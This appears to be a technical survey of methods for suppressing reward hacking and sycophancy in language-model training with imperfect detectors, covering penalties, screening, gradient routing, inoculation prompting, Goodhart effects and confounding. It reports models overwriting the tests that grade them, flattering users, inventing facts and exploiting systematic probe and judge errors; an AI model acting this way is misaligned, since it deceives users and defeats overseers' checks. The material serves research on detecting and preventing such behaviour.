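| Dropped, baseline from the remaining replies | +0.24 |
| Dropped, baseline from all replies | +0.34 |
| Penalty with k = 2 | −0.40 |
| Dropped, no baseline, plain replies earn 1 | −0.50 |

The last row differs because, without a baseline, every reply with a positive reward becomes more likely. Dropping a reply then removes its whole reward, which amounts to a penalty. Filtering works in supervised fine-tuning for a similar reason. The model imitates whatever remains, so it moves away from what the developer removed.

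GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes screening weaker still. If flattery is the only thing that makes rewards differ, screening reduces the push to √((1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)), or 0.42, of what it would be without a detector. (These are illustrative calculations.)

### Penalties and screening in experiments

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared the two methods on programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in an environment where it could replace the tests that graded its programs. Without intervention, it learned to hack in every run and did so on 79% of evaluation problems. They tried several detectors with each method, with three runs per setting:

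- the ground truth
- the ground truth with random errors, which lowered its accuracy to 90% or 70%
- a probe
- a language-model judge

Penalties suppressed hacking more reliably than screening did. Across all detectors, with equal numbers of runs for each method, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. With the judge, two of the three screening runs ended in hacking. However, screening did less harm to the model's programming. At equal detector accuracy, the share of problems solved was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3).

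Most screening runs with an imperfect detector did not fail, though the derivation above might suggest that they all should. This is probably because hacking was very rare at first. For a rare trait, the push shrinks to about 1 − TPR of its usual size, so a detector that catches 90% of hacks slows their growth roughly tenfold. The runs lasted only 200 steps, and hacking took 80 to 100 steps to emerge even without intervention.

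Results varied a lot between runs with the same settings. Most runs either suppressed hacking completely or ended with hacking in 40–60% of outputs. The penalty with the 90% accurate detector had an average hacking rate of 15% because a single run failed.

The threshold J > b/k helps to explain why that setting was so unstable. A hack earned the same 3 points as a correct program. If the model solves a share c of problems honestly, hacking earns 3(1 − c) more on average than an honest attempt. The penalty was also 3 points, so it discourages hacking only if

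J > 1 − c.

The model solved about 20% of the training problems at the start, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Flipping 10% of the true labels also gives a J of exactly 0.8, so hacking and honest work earned the same on average, and small differences between runs could tip the outcome either way. (This calculation assumes that the detector flags honest attempts at the same rate whether they are right or wrong.)

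The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, but the penalty based on it kept hacking at 0% in all three runs. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking. If so, some of its false alarms were useful in a way that random errors can't be, because they discouraged behaviour that leads to hacks.

### Larger experiments in 2026

In a follow-up paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda used ten runs per setting and twice as many steps on the programming task. This time the basic probe and judge penalties failed in most runs. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the hacks themselves, but the new one was trained on unrelated examples of deception. On hacks from this environment, the new probe had a TPR of 0.51 and an FPR of 0.10, for a J of 0.41.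 The judge had a J of 0.64. Both are below the threshold of 0.8, so these penalties were too weak at the start of training, before any change in the detectors' accuracy.

Random error does not explain everything, though. A simulated detector with 70% accuracy has a J of only 0.4, yet it suppressed hacking at least as well as the judge. Wong and colleagues conclude that the pattern of a detector's errors can matter more than its initial accuracy, because a model can learn to exploit systematic errors. Other judges tended to share these errors. In runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43 points, three judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 points on the same outputs, so any of them would have made a poor second filter.

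Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, as the formula predicts. But when the penalty was twice the reward for a correct program and grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers. Screening stopped the model from changing its internal activations in ways that caused probe errors, though some runs still learned to hack by exploiting errors the probe had made from the start. With judges, screening did not help.

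Easier problems also reduced hacking. On a training set where the model initially solved 49% of problems, 60% of runs without a detector learned to hack, compared with 100% on the standard set. A model that is better at the task gets more reward from honest work, which lowers b, and the threshold for J falls from 0.8 to 0.51.

### Sycophancy in medical chat

The 2026 paper also covers a medical chat task that rewards sycophancy. The same team introduced this task in a workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026). Each patient's question ends with a suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point if its answer matches a physician's and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient.

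A penalty based on a sycophancy probe did not reduce sycophancy. The probe flagged 18% of sycophantic answers and 10% of the others, for a J of 0.08. Wong and colleagues then lowered the probe's threshold, switched from penalties to screening and replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 points compared with training without a detector, to about the level of a model that had never been rewarded for agreeing. The share of correct answers fell by 1.2 points. A judge-based version with a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier questions reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss in performance.

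It may seem surprising that screening succeeded with this probe. Even at the lower threshold its J was only 0.27, and it flagged 48% of the answers that were not sycophantic. The easier questions may explain much of the success. On the original questions, the untrained model was right about 25% of the time, so an honest attempt earned about 0.25 points and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5. On the easier questions it was right 56% of the time, so honesty paid slightly better than agreement. Screening then no longer had to work against the reward. (This is a rough calculation, which assumes that a wrong suggestion does not change the model's chance of answering correctly.)

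Screening did much less in a biography-writing task that rewarded the model for inventing facts. With a hallucination probe and the same kinds of changes, it lowered the hacking rate by only 9 percentage points. The reward was one obstacle, and another was that the probe's TPR fell to about 30% on the hacks that emerged during training.

### Sending flagged examples to removable parameters

Flags can also decide which part of the network learns from an example. This technique is called gradient routing. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, reported that it outperformed data filtering when they had labels for only some of the unwanted examples. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted it to language models in a method they call GRAFT:

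1. Add two sets of new neurons to the model, one to retain and one to forget.
2. Let unflagged examples update both sets, but let flagged examples update only the forget set.
3. Delete the forget set after training.

The model also trains on some tasks with the forget set switched off, so that it learns to work without it.

Missed examples still update the retain set, so the reason this should beat a filter is not obvious. Ward and colleagues suggest several reasons. The forget set may already contain features for hacking, in which case a missed hack mostly strengthens those features. A model that already hacks in a way the detector catches is also less likely to learn other ways. They describe their evidence about these mechanisms as limited.

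They tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with a variant of the arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code* and a detector that recognised only one of three types of hack. A penalty eliminated that type, but the model used another in about 26% of its outputs, whatever the size of the penalty. With GRAFT, the full model hacked in up to 38% of outputs during training. Deleting the forget set reduced hacking of all types to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. In a control where all examples updated both sets, the model still hacked about 22% of the time after the deletion.

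In the same paper, Ward and colleagues also tested random misses. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of programming work, half of which contained hacks, and labelled a random 20% of the hacks. By the filtering formula, a TPR of 0.2 and an FPR of zero leave a dataset in which 44% of examples are hacks. When a prompt told the trained models to hack, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods, including the control without routing, hacked less than about 5% of the time, and the experiment could not distinguish between them. It used only one run per method and 99 test tasks.

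GRAFT often improved performance on the intended task less than a penalty did, possibly because some useful skills ended up in the forget set. It can also fail if the forget set learns only the forms of the trait that the detector recognises.

### Asking for the trait during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, such as flattery, then removes it when people use the model. If the instruction already accounts for the flattery in a reply, training pushes the model less toward flattering without being asked. The same instruction can go on every example, so the developer doesn't have to flag individual ones, and a detector's misses don't matter. But the developer has to know in advance which trait to ask for.

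*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in supervised fine-tuning. Qwen2-7B was trained on a dataset in which every program was written only to pass a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training.

For sycophancy, they trained Gemma 2B on replies that praised a user's solution to an arithmetic problem and then confirmed it. The users in the training data were always right, so the model learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Most instructions to treat the user as correct reduced this, but changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong answers. A developer who wants less flattery and less agreement may therefore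 need to inoculate against each separately.

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that best elicits the trait before training. The correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the trait and how well it inoculated the model was 0.57 for sycophancy and between 0.57 and 0.90 in three other settings. They also note that training for longer sometimes weakened the protection, and that some inoculated models complied more often with harmful requests.

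In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found a similar sensitivity to wording. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general. Calling the assistant "malicious" in the training prompt nearly eliminated the misalignment, while calling it "evil" had much less effect.

The results in reinforcement learning are weaker. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave modest protection on average, and some runs learned to hack almost completely. Khalifa and colleagues got hacking below 20% with inoculation, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered.

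### Whether inoculation removes the trait

Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting comes from the change of prompt between training and testing. A model that always sees the same instruction in training may learn to show the trait only when that instruction is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that fixed prompts with arbitrary content can also keep learned traits, including ones the developer wants, from appearing at test time. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompts brought back the wanted traits, but often the unwanted ones too. They could not determine how much of the benefit the change of prompt explains, and the amount seems to depend strongly on the set-up.

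The change of prompt explains only part of the effect. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions worked much less well than ones that asked for the trait. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared inoculation with placebo prompts on three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the trait protected better than placebos. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test.

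Still, some prompts can bring a suppressed trait back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used training data that led models to identify as Hitler. After inoculation with a prompt about answering as a well-known historical person might, no model identified as Hitler when tested without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt, 90% did, and close paraphrases also produced high rates. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts are also more likely to revive the behaviour if they produce activations similar to those from the inoculation prompt. A developer therefore can't find all the triggers by searching for similar text, and a test on ordinary prompts may underestimate how much of the trait remains.

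For sycophancy, a further problem is that a model can agree with fewer false answers without correcting them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of the arithmetic task, with 16 inoculation prompts in two positions and four runs of each. Placing the prompt after the user's message reduced agreement with false answers by 20.9 points on average, and by 55.3 points in the best case. But in every condition, the models rejected the false answer and gave the correct one in fewer than 0.6% of replies. Otherwise they refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided taking a position, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

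If the detector flags only agreement, all of these replies count as successes. A gold label for this kind of sycophancy should therefore record both whether the model agreed and whether it corrected the mistake.

### Traits that pass through clean data

The filtering formula assumes that a model learns a trait only from examples that show it. But in subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up a trait of that model even when the outputs contain no visible sign of it. Even a perfect detector of visible flattery would find nothing to flag, so a filter can't help. Inoculation prompting doesn't require identifying the examples that carry the trait, and Tan and colleagues report that it reduces this kind of transfer.

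Traits can also survive perfect filtering when the filter's definition leaves out related behavior. When *Steering RL Training* used the ground truth as the detector, screening removed every hack from the updates, but hacking still rose slowly to 0.9%. Some programs solved the problem correctly and also replaced the tests. These did not count as hacks, so they stayed in training and earned full reward, and the model learned to replace tests more often. A penalty based on the same ground truth kept hacking at about 0%.

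## Choosing outputs by a noisy trait score

A developer can also use a continuous trait score without turning it into a flag. The simplest way is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n replies to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the lowest flattery score, either to show to the user or to train on. Reinforcement learning with the score as a penalty similarly favours low-scoring replies. But a reply can score low because it flatters little or because an error lowered its score, and selection favours both kinds of reply.

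### Regression to the mean

Suppose that the score has classical error, which is independent of the trait, and that trait and error are both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for what a score then reveals. Applied to flattery, it is

expected trait = average trait + reliability × (score − average score).

If the score's reliability is 0.5, replies that score 2 points below the mean are, on average, only 1 point below it in actual flattery. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

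For best-of-16 selection, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The lowest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean.
2. At reliability 0.5, the error has the same variance as the trait, so one standard deviation of the score equals √2, or 1.41, standard deviations of the trait. The chosen score is therefore 2.50 trait standard deviations below average.
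3. Half of that is real, so flattery falls by 1.25 of its own standard deviations.

A perfect score would have reduced flattery by 1.77 standard deviations. With a noisy score, the reduction is 1.77 × √reliability, which is 1.56 for the single annotator from *Sycophantic Praise*. If the reliability were 0.5, the developer would need about 100 replies per prompt to get the same reduction as a perfect score gives with 16.

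The loss of effectiveness is moderate, but the scores of the chosen replies overstate the improvement by a factor of two. Rescoring those replies with a second detector removes the overstatement if its errors are independent of the first detector's.

Training with a KL penalty gives a similar result. If each reply always gets the same score, independent normal error doesn't change how far flattery falls for a given penalty weight. It does make the policy move further from the reference model, because the policy also shifts towards replies with lucky errors. For a fixed KL divergence, the reduction in flattery again shrinks by √reliability. (This is an illustrative calculation for the best possible policy.)

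### Regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind it. In "regressional Goodhart", selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise, which opens a gap between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. In "extremal Goodhart", selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.

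On its own, regressional Goodhart is fairly harmless. With normal, independent error, a lower score always means less flattery on average, so stronger selection keeps helping. Gao and colleagues point out that their own experiments must therefore involve something else. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. As they selected harder on a small model's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

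gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-n this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held up in a test at n = 60,000.

### Why the shape of the error matters

Rare, extreme errors can make selection backfire. For example, a score might measure flattery perfectly, except that one reply in 1,000, chosen at random, scores ten standard deviations below average regardless of its content. This score has a reliability of 0.91. The table compares it with a score that has normally distributed error and a reliability of only 0.5. It shows illustrative calculations of how far flattery falls, in standard deviations.

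| Replies per prompt | Perfect score | Normal error, reliability 0.5 | Rare extreme errors, reliability 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 4,000 | 3.62 | 2.56 | 0.07 |

With 4,000 replies, at least one almost certainly has an extreme error, and the developer chooses a reply that is no less flattering than average. The developer can't detect this problem from the reliability, and probably wouldn't detect it with a typical validation set either, because 500 random replies have only a 39% chance of including any such error.

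Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the general pattern for outputs whose true quality is bounded. If the error is independent of quality, what happens as n grows depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare:

- With normal error, selection approaches the best possible quality.
- With Laplace error, whose tail shrinks exponentially, quality levels off somewhere between the average and the best.
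- With heavy-tailed error, quality eventually returns to the average.

The correlation between score and truth affects how soon a decline appears, but not whether it appears. A defect that affects only the most extreme 1/n of scores is nearly invisible until the developer draws about n samples. In simulations with up to 512 samples, the heaviest-tailed errors always produced a decline. An error distribution with a much thinner but still heavy tail produced none, because its decline would have appeared only with more samples.

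Even normal error can cause trouble if its size depends on the trait. Suppose that the detector's scores vary more for flattering replies than for plain ones. Flattering replies score higher on average, but the very lowest scores still come mostly from them. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the two groups' most extreme scores meet:

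n = exp(gap between the means² / (2 × difference between the standard deviations²)).

If the means are 1.5 points apart and the standard deviations are 1 for plain replies and 1.5 for flattering ones, this gives n ≈ 90. Above roughly that number, drawing more samples tends to increase flattery. Gui and colleagues prove that this kind of selection can do worse than choosing at random.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

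*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may not keep the policy away from such extremes. The paper writes the reward as true quality plus error. In the flattery example, the reward is the trait score with its sign reversed, so a large positive error makes a flattering reply look plain. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

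The central theorem of Kwa and colleagues is that if the reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference can be only slightly better than it. The reward can therefore grow without limit while true quality barely improves, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

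A numerical example shows why the KL penalty fails. Suppose a score is exact except for one reply in a million, which gets 1,000 trait standard deviations too much reward. A policy that produces such replies one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 1. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.006, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. At the penalty weight of 0.5 used earlier, the penalty is 0.003 for a gain of 1, although 99.9% of the policy's replies are as flattering as before. If the error is heavy-tailed, the policy can keep gaining reward in this way from ever rarer and larger errors.

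The result for light-tailed error is more encouraging but needs more assumptions. If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then quality rises without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider a developer who keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of quality and sufficiently heavier-tailed, the average quality of the kept outputs approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises.

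These theorems show that bad policies with high rewards exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which might still improve true quality. They think failure is more likely if the developer caps the divergence. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic form of this failure, so a judge's rating from 1 to 9 is safer in this respect than a probe's raw output, which may have no limit. But the table above shows that a bounded score can still mislead when its extreme values are mostly errors.

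### Whether real reward errors are heavy-tailed

The direct evidence suggests light tails, but it is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, although the result for Starling on random sequences was ambiguous. An automated search for high-reward sequences raised the reward only slightly, with a large increase in KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. The tests also measured rewards rather than errors, and light-tailed rewards make light-tailed errors likely but not certain.

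Light-tailed errors also don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on true quality, while their more encouraging theorems assume that errors don't. They give an example in which strong selection brings no improvement because only outputs of middling quality have any error, even though that error is normally distributed and averages zero at every level of quality.

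Gui and colleagues avoided the question of tails by checking whether the highest-scoring outputs were good. They used public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than average, and all six involved writing Python programs. In the worst case, selecting the best-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 17.1 percentage points compared with choosing at random. With a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the share fell by 16.5 points. We can't tell from these data what would happen with more than 32 samples, and they concern correct answers, not traits such as flattery.

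The shape of the scores alone did not predict where a limit on n would help. A measure of the spread of the top scores did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.36 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Checking the top scores against correct answers gave an AUC of 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.97. A developer who plans to select strongly for low flattery should therefore collect gold labels for the lowest-scoring replies, not just for a random sample.

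### What a correlation can guarantee

A developer who doesn't know how the error is distributed may still know how well the score correlates with the true trait on ordinary replies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this kind of correlation to define reward hacking. It calls the reward used in training a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

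Their traffic simulation illustrates the definition. When cars drive as humans do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. But a policy trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which let traffic on the motorway move faster but kept the cars waiting on the ramps from ever joining it.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

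true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

- The true gain is how much more true reward the new policy earns than the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy.
- The proxy gain is the same quantity for the proxy, which the developer can measure.
- χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. For each output, take its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's outputs, minus 1.
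- The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward doesn't explain. With a perfect proxy it is zero, and the whole proxy gain is real.

The bound holds only if the reference policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy might do. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for a given χ², the largest gain the bound can guarantee shrinks as the proxy gets worse (as r falls), even though the factor 1/r grows.

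Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter version by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

The flattery score has reliability 0.5, so r is √0.5, or about 0.71. Best-of-n selection has χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1. The table applies both bounds, assuming scores follow the same normal distribution for every prompt. The gains are reductions in flattery.

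| | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 1.03 | 1.77 |
| χ² | 1.29 | 7.26 |
| Guaranteed true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.32 | −0.20 |
| Guaranteed true gain, Liu and colleagues | 0.39 | −0.19 |
| Expected true gain if the error is normal and independent | 0.73 | 1.25 |

If we know only the correlation, we can guarantee that best-of-4 reduces flattery, but we can't rule out that best-of-16 slightly increases it. The expected reduction of 1.25 standard deviations depends on the assumption about how the errors are distributed.

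### Penalties for moving away from the reference

The bound suggests subtracting √χ² from the proxy reward, weighted by the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A less accurate score therefore needs a heavier penalty. The χ² penalty discourages making rare outputs common much more strongly than a KL penalty does. If an output becomes 100 times more likely, its term in the KL divergence contains the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, while its term in χ² contains 100.

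In the example with one wrong score in a million, χ² is about 1 even though the KL divergence is only 0.006. With the recommended weight, the penalty is also about 1 and cancels the false gain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar recommendation with a different argument in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They prove that penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes log(1 + χ²), can limit the reward a policy gains from heavy tails where a KL penalty can't.

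Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a chat model and a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. They compared KL with χ² penalties, and action with occupancy penalties. An action penalty compares the choices that two policies make in the same situation. An occupancy penalty compares how often they end up in each situation and what they do there. The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for that method. Higher is better.

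| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

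Without a penalty, every trained policy did worse than the reference. Penalizing changes in occupancy instead of actions usually helped more than replacing KL with χ². In the insulin simulation, for example, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels but barely increased the action penalty. For a chat model that writes a single reply, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, so a developer trying to reduce flattery could gain only from switching to χ². In the chat experiment, that gain was 0.13 points, less than the variation of 0.27 between KL runs.

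The table may also overstate how well all the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weights using the true reward, which a developer can't fully observe. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping training early did, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Liu and colleagues trained policies directly against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation r. Across five environments, these policies had better worst-case results than ones trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty. Both methods need an estimate of r, so the developer still has to collect gold labels on the reference model's replies.

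## Removing a trait from preference data with an imperfect measure

Developers can also try to remove the trait from the reward by measuring flattery in the preference data, estimating how much it raises approval, and subtracting that amount. Because flattery is a confounder here, a noisy measure of it leaves residual confounding, so the reward model rewards features that tend to accompany flattery more than it should.

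### How much a noisy score removes

Suppose approval depends on flattery, D, and on some other feature of a reply, X, such as a confident tone:

approval = aX + γD + noise,

where a and γ are the true effects. X and D each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r. The developer can measure tone exactly but has only a noisy flattery score, W = D + random error, with reliability ρ. A regression of approval on X and W then works as follows:

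1. X already predicts part of the score. The part it doesn't predict contains flattery with a variance of 1 − r² and error with a variance of (1 − ρ)/ρ.
2. Because of this error, the coefficient on W is only γs, where s is flattery's share of the variance in step 1: s = ρ(1 − r²)/(1 − ρr²).
3. That leaves γ(1 − s) of flattery's effect unexplained. Each unit of X comes with r units of flattery on average, so the regression credits X with a + γr(1 − s) instead of a.

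Brunner and Austin give a more general formula that also allows for errors in X and reduces to this one if X has none. Without adjustment for flattery, the credit given to X would be a + γr, so s is also the share of the false credit that the adjustment removes. s is never larger than the reliability, and it shrinks as the correlation between the two features grows.

For example, suppose tone is worthless (a = 0), with γ = 1, r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7. Then s = 0.525/0.825 = 0.64, and the regression gives tone a credit of 0.18, compared with 0.50 without adjusting for flattery. The table shows the credit for a worthless feature in other cases.

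| Reliability of the flattery measure | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The formula also holds for a yes-or-no flag with random errors. If r is 0.5 and 20% of replies flatter, the example classifier's flags have a reliability of 0.43, and adjusting for them removes 36% of tone's false credit. With the same r, if 5% of replies flatter, reliability falls to 0.20 and the adjustment removes 16%.

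Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, and this tends to make the measure worse. Subtracting one reply's score from the other's cancels any flattery the replies share, but not their independent errors. If the levels of flattery in the two replies have a correlation of 0.5, a score with a reliability of 0.70 produces differences with a reliability of only 0.54. Tone's credit then rises from 0.18 to 0.27. (These are illustrative calculations. Reward models typically fit a logistic curve instead of a straight line, so the numbers are approximate for them.)

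Traits correlate with harmless features in real replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that a language-model judge labelled as endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. If raters like endorsement, a reward model that adjusts for it using a noisy judge's labels will also learn to prefer shorter replies.

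### What the corrected reward still encourages

The developer can use the regression in two ways. One is to discard the flattery term and reward only the other features, which gives the policy 0.18 for each unit of a worthless confident tone. The other is to subtract the fitted term, 0.64W, from the original reward. Each unit of flattery raises W by 1 on average, so the corrected reward still rises by 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 per unit of flattery.

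If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.5, flattery and the errors are normally distributed, and a reply gets the same score every time it is scored, training with the correction raises flattery by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 2 without it. But the average flattery score rises by only 0.18, because training also favours replies whose flattery the score underestimates.

Checking the corrected reward with the same score won't reveal the problem. If the developer regresses the corrected reward on tone and W, the coefficient on W is exactly zero, no matter how reliable W is. Lamparth and colleagues make a similar point about debiasing methods that estimate how much a reward depends on a measured feature and subtract that part. The corrected reward passes a check for that feature on the same data by construction.

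Subtracting W with a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.64 would cancel the average reward for flattery. But the regression doesn't provide the correct coefficient. Finding it requires an estimate of W's reliability or a second measure of the trait, as the section on corrections explains.

### Why more data makes false findings more likely

Collecting more preference data leaves this false credit in place and makes the developer more likely to mistake it for a real effect. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and neither affects the other. In a sample of 120 days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. But when they controlled instead for people's ratings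 of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation was still 0.33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, and the correlation remained statistically significant after controlling for the ratings in 92% of cases.

A test at the usual 5% level should find a nonexistent effect only 5% of the time. With a noisy control variable, that rate approaches 100% as the sample grows. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a rate of 25% for a sample of 30,000, even with weak correlations of 0.2 and a respectable reliability of 0.80 for both measures. At a reliability of 0.40, the rate is 76%.

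The same happens with the worthless confident tone. Suppose flattery explains a tenth of the variation in approval, and the developer adjusts for it using the score with reliability 0.70. We calculate that the developer's chance of wrongly concluding that tone matters would be about 16% with 300 replies, 40% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000.

Westfall and Yarkoni also find that these errors are most common at moderate reliability, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. If both variables are extremely noisy, the analysis can't detect anything, including false effects. But many harmless features, such as length, are easy to measure exactly, and then a noisier flattery score always leaves more false credit.

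Noise can also make one trait look like two. If one judge scores "flattery" and another scores "excessive warmth", both scores could predict approval in the same regression even if they are noisy measures of a single trait, because each contains some information that the other lacks. Westfall and Yarkoni give an example with reliabilities of 0.80 and a true correlation of 0.5 between trait and outcome. With 300 observations, both measures appear to predict the outcome independently more than 65% of the time.

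Brunner and Austin ran 75 million simulations of this kind of error. The table shows how often a standard test wrongly found that a variable had an effect, when that variable had a correlation of 0.75 with the real cause and both measures had a reliability of 0.90.

| Sample size | Cause explains 25% of the outcome | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| 250 | 14% | 31% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 83% | 99.6% |

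(The paper labels this column of its table 0.4, but the error rates fit the value of 0.75 given in its text.)

The problem also occurs with yes-or-no labels and logistic regression. In one simulation, the control variable was a yes-or-no label that was right 60% of the time, and the variable being tested was right 90% of the time. With 250 observations, Brunner and Austin found a false effect in 983 of 1,000 datasets. In another simulation with a poor control variable, logistic regression, which is closer to what reward models use, produced a false effect in 957 of 1,000 datasets.

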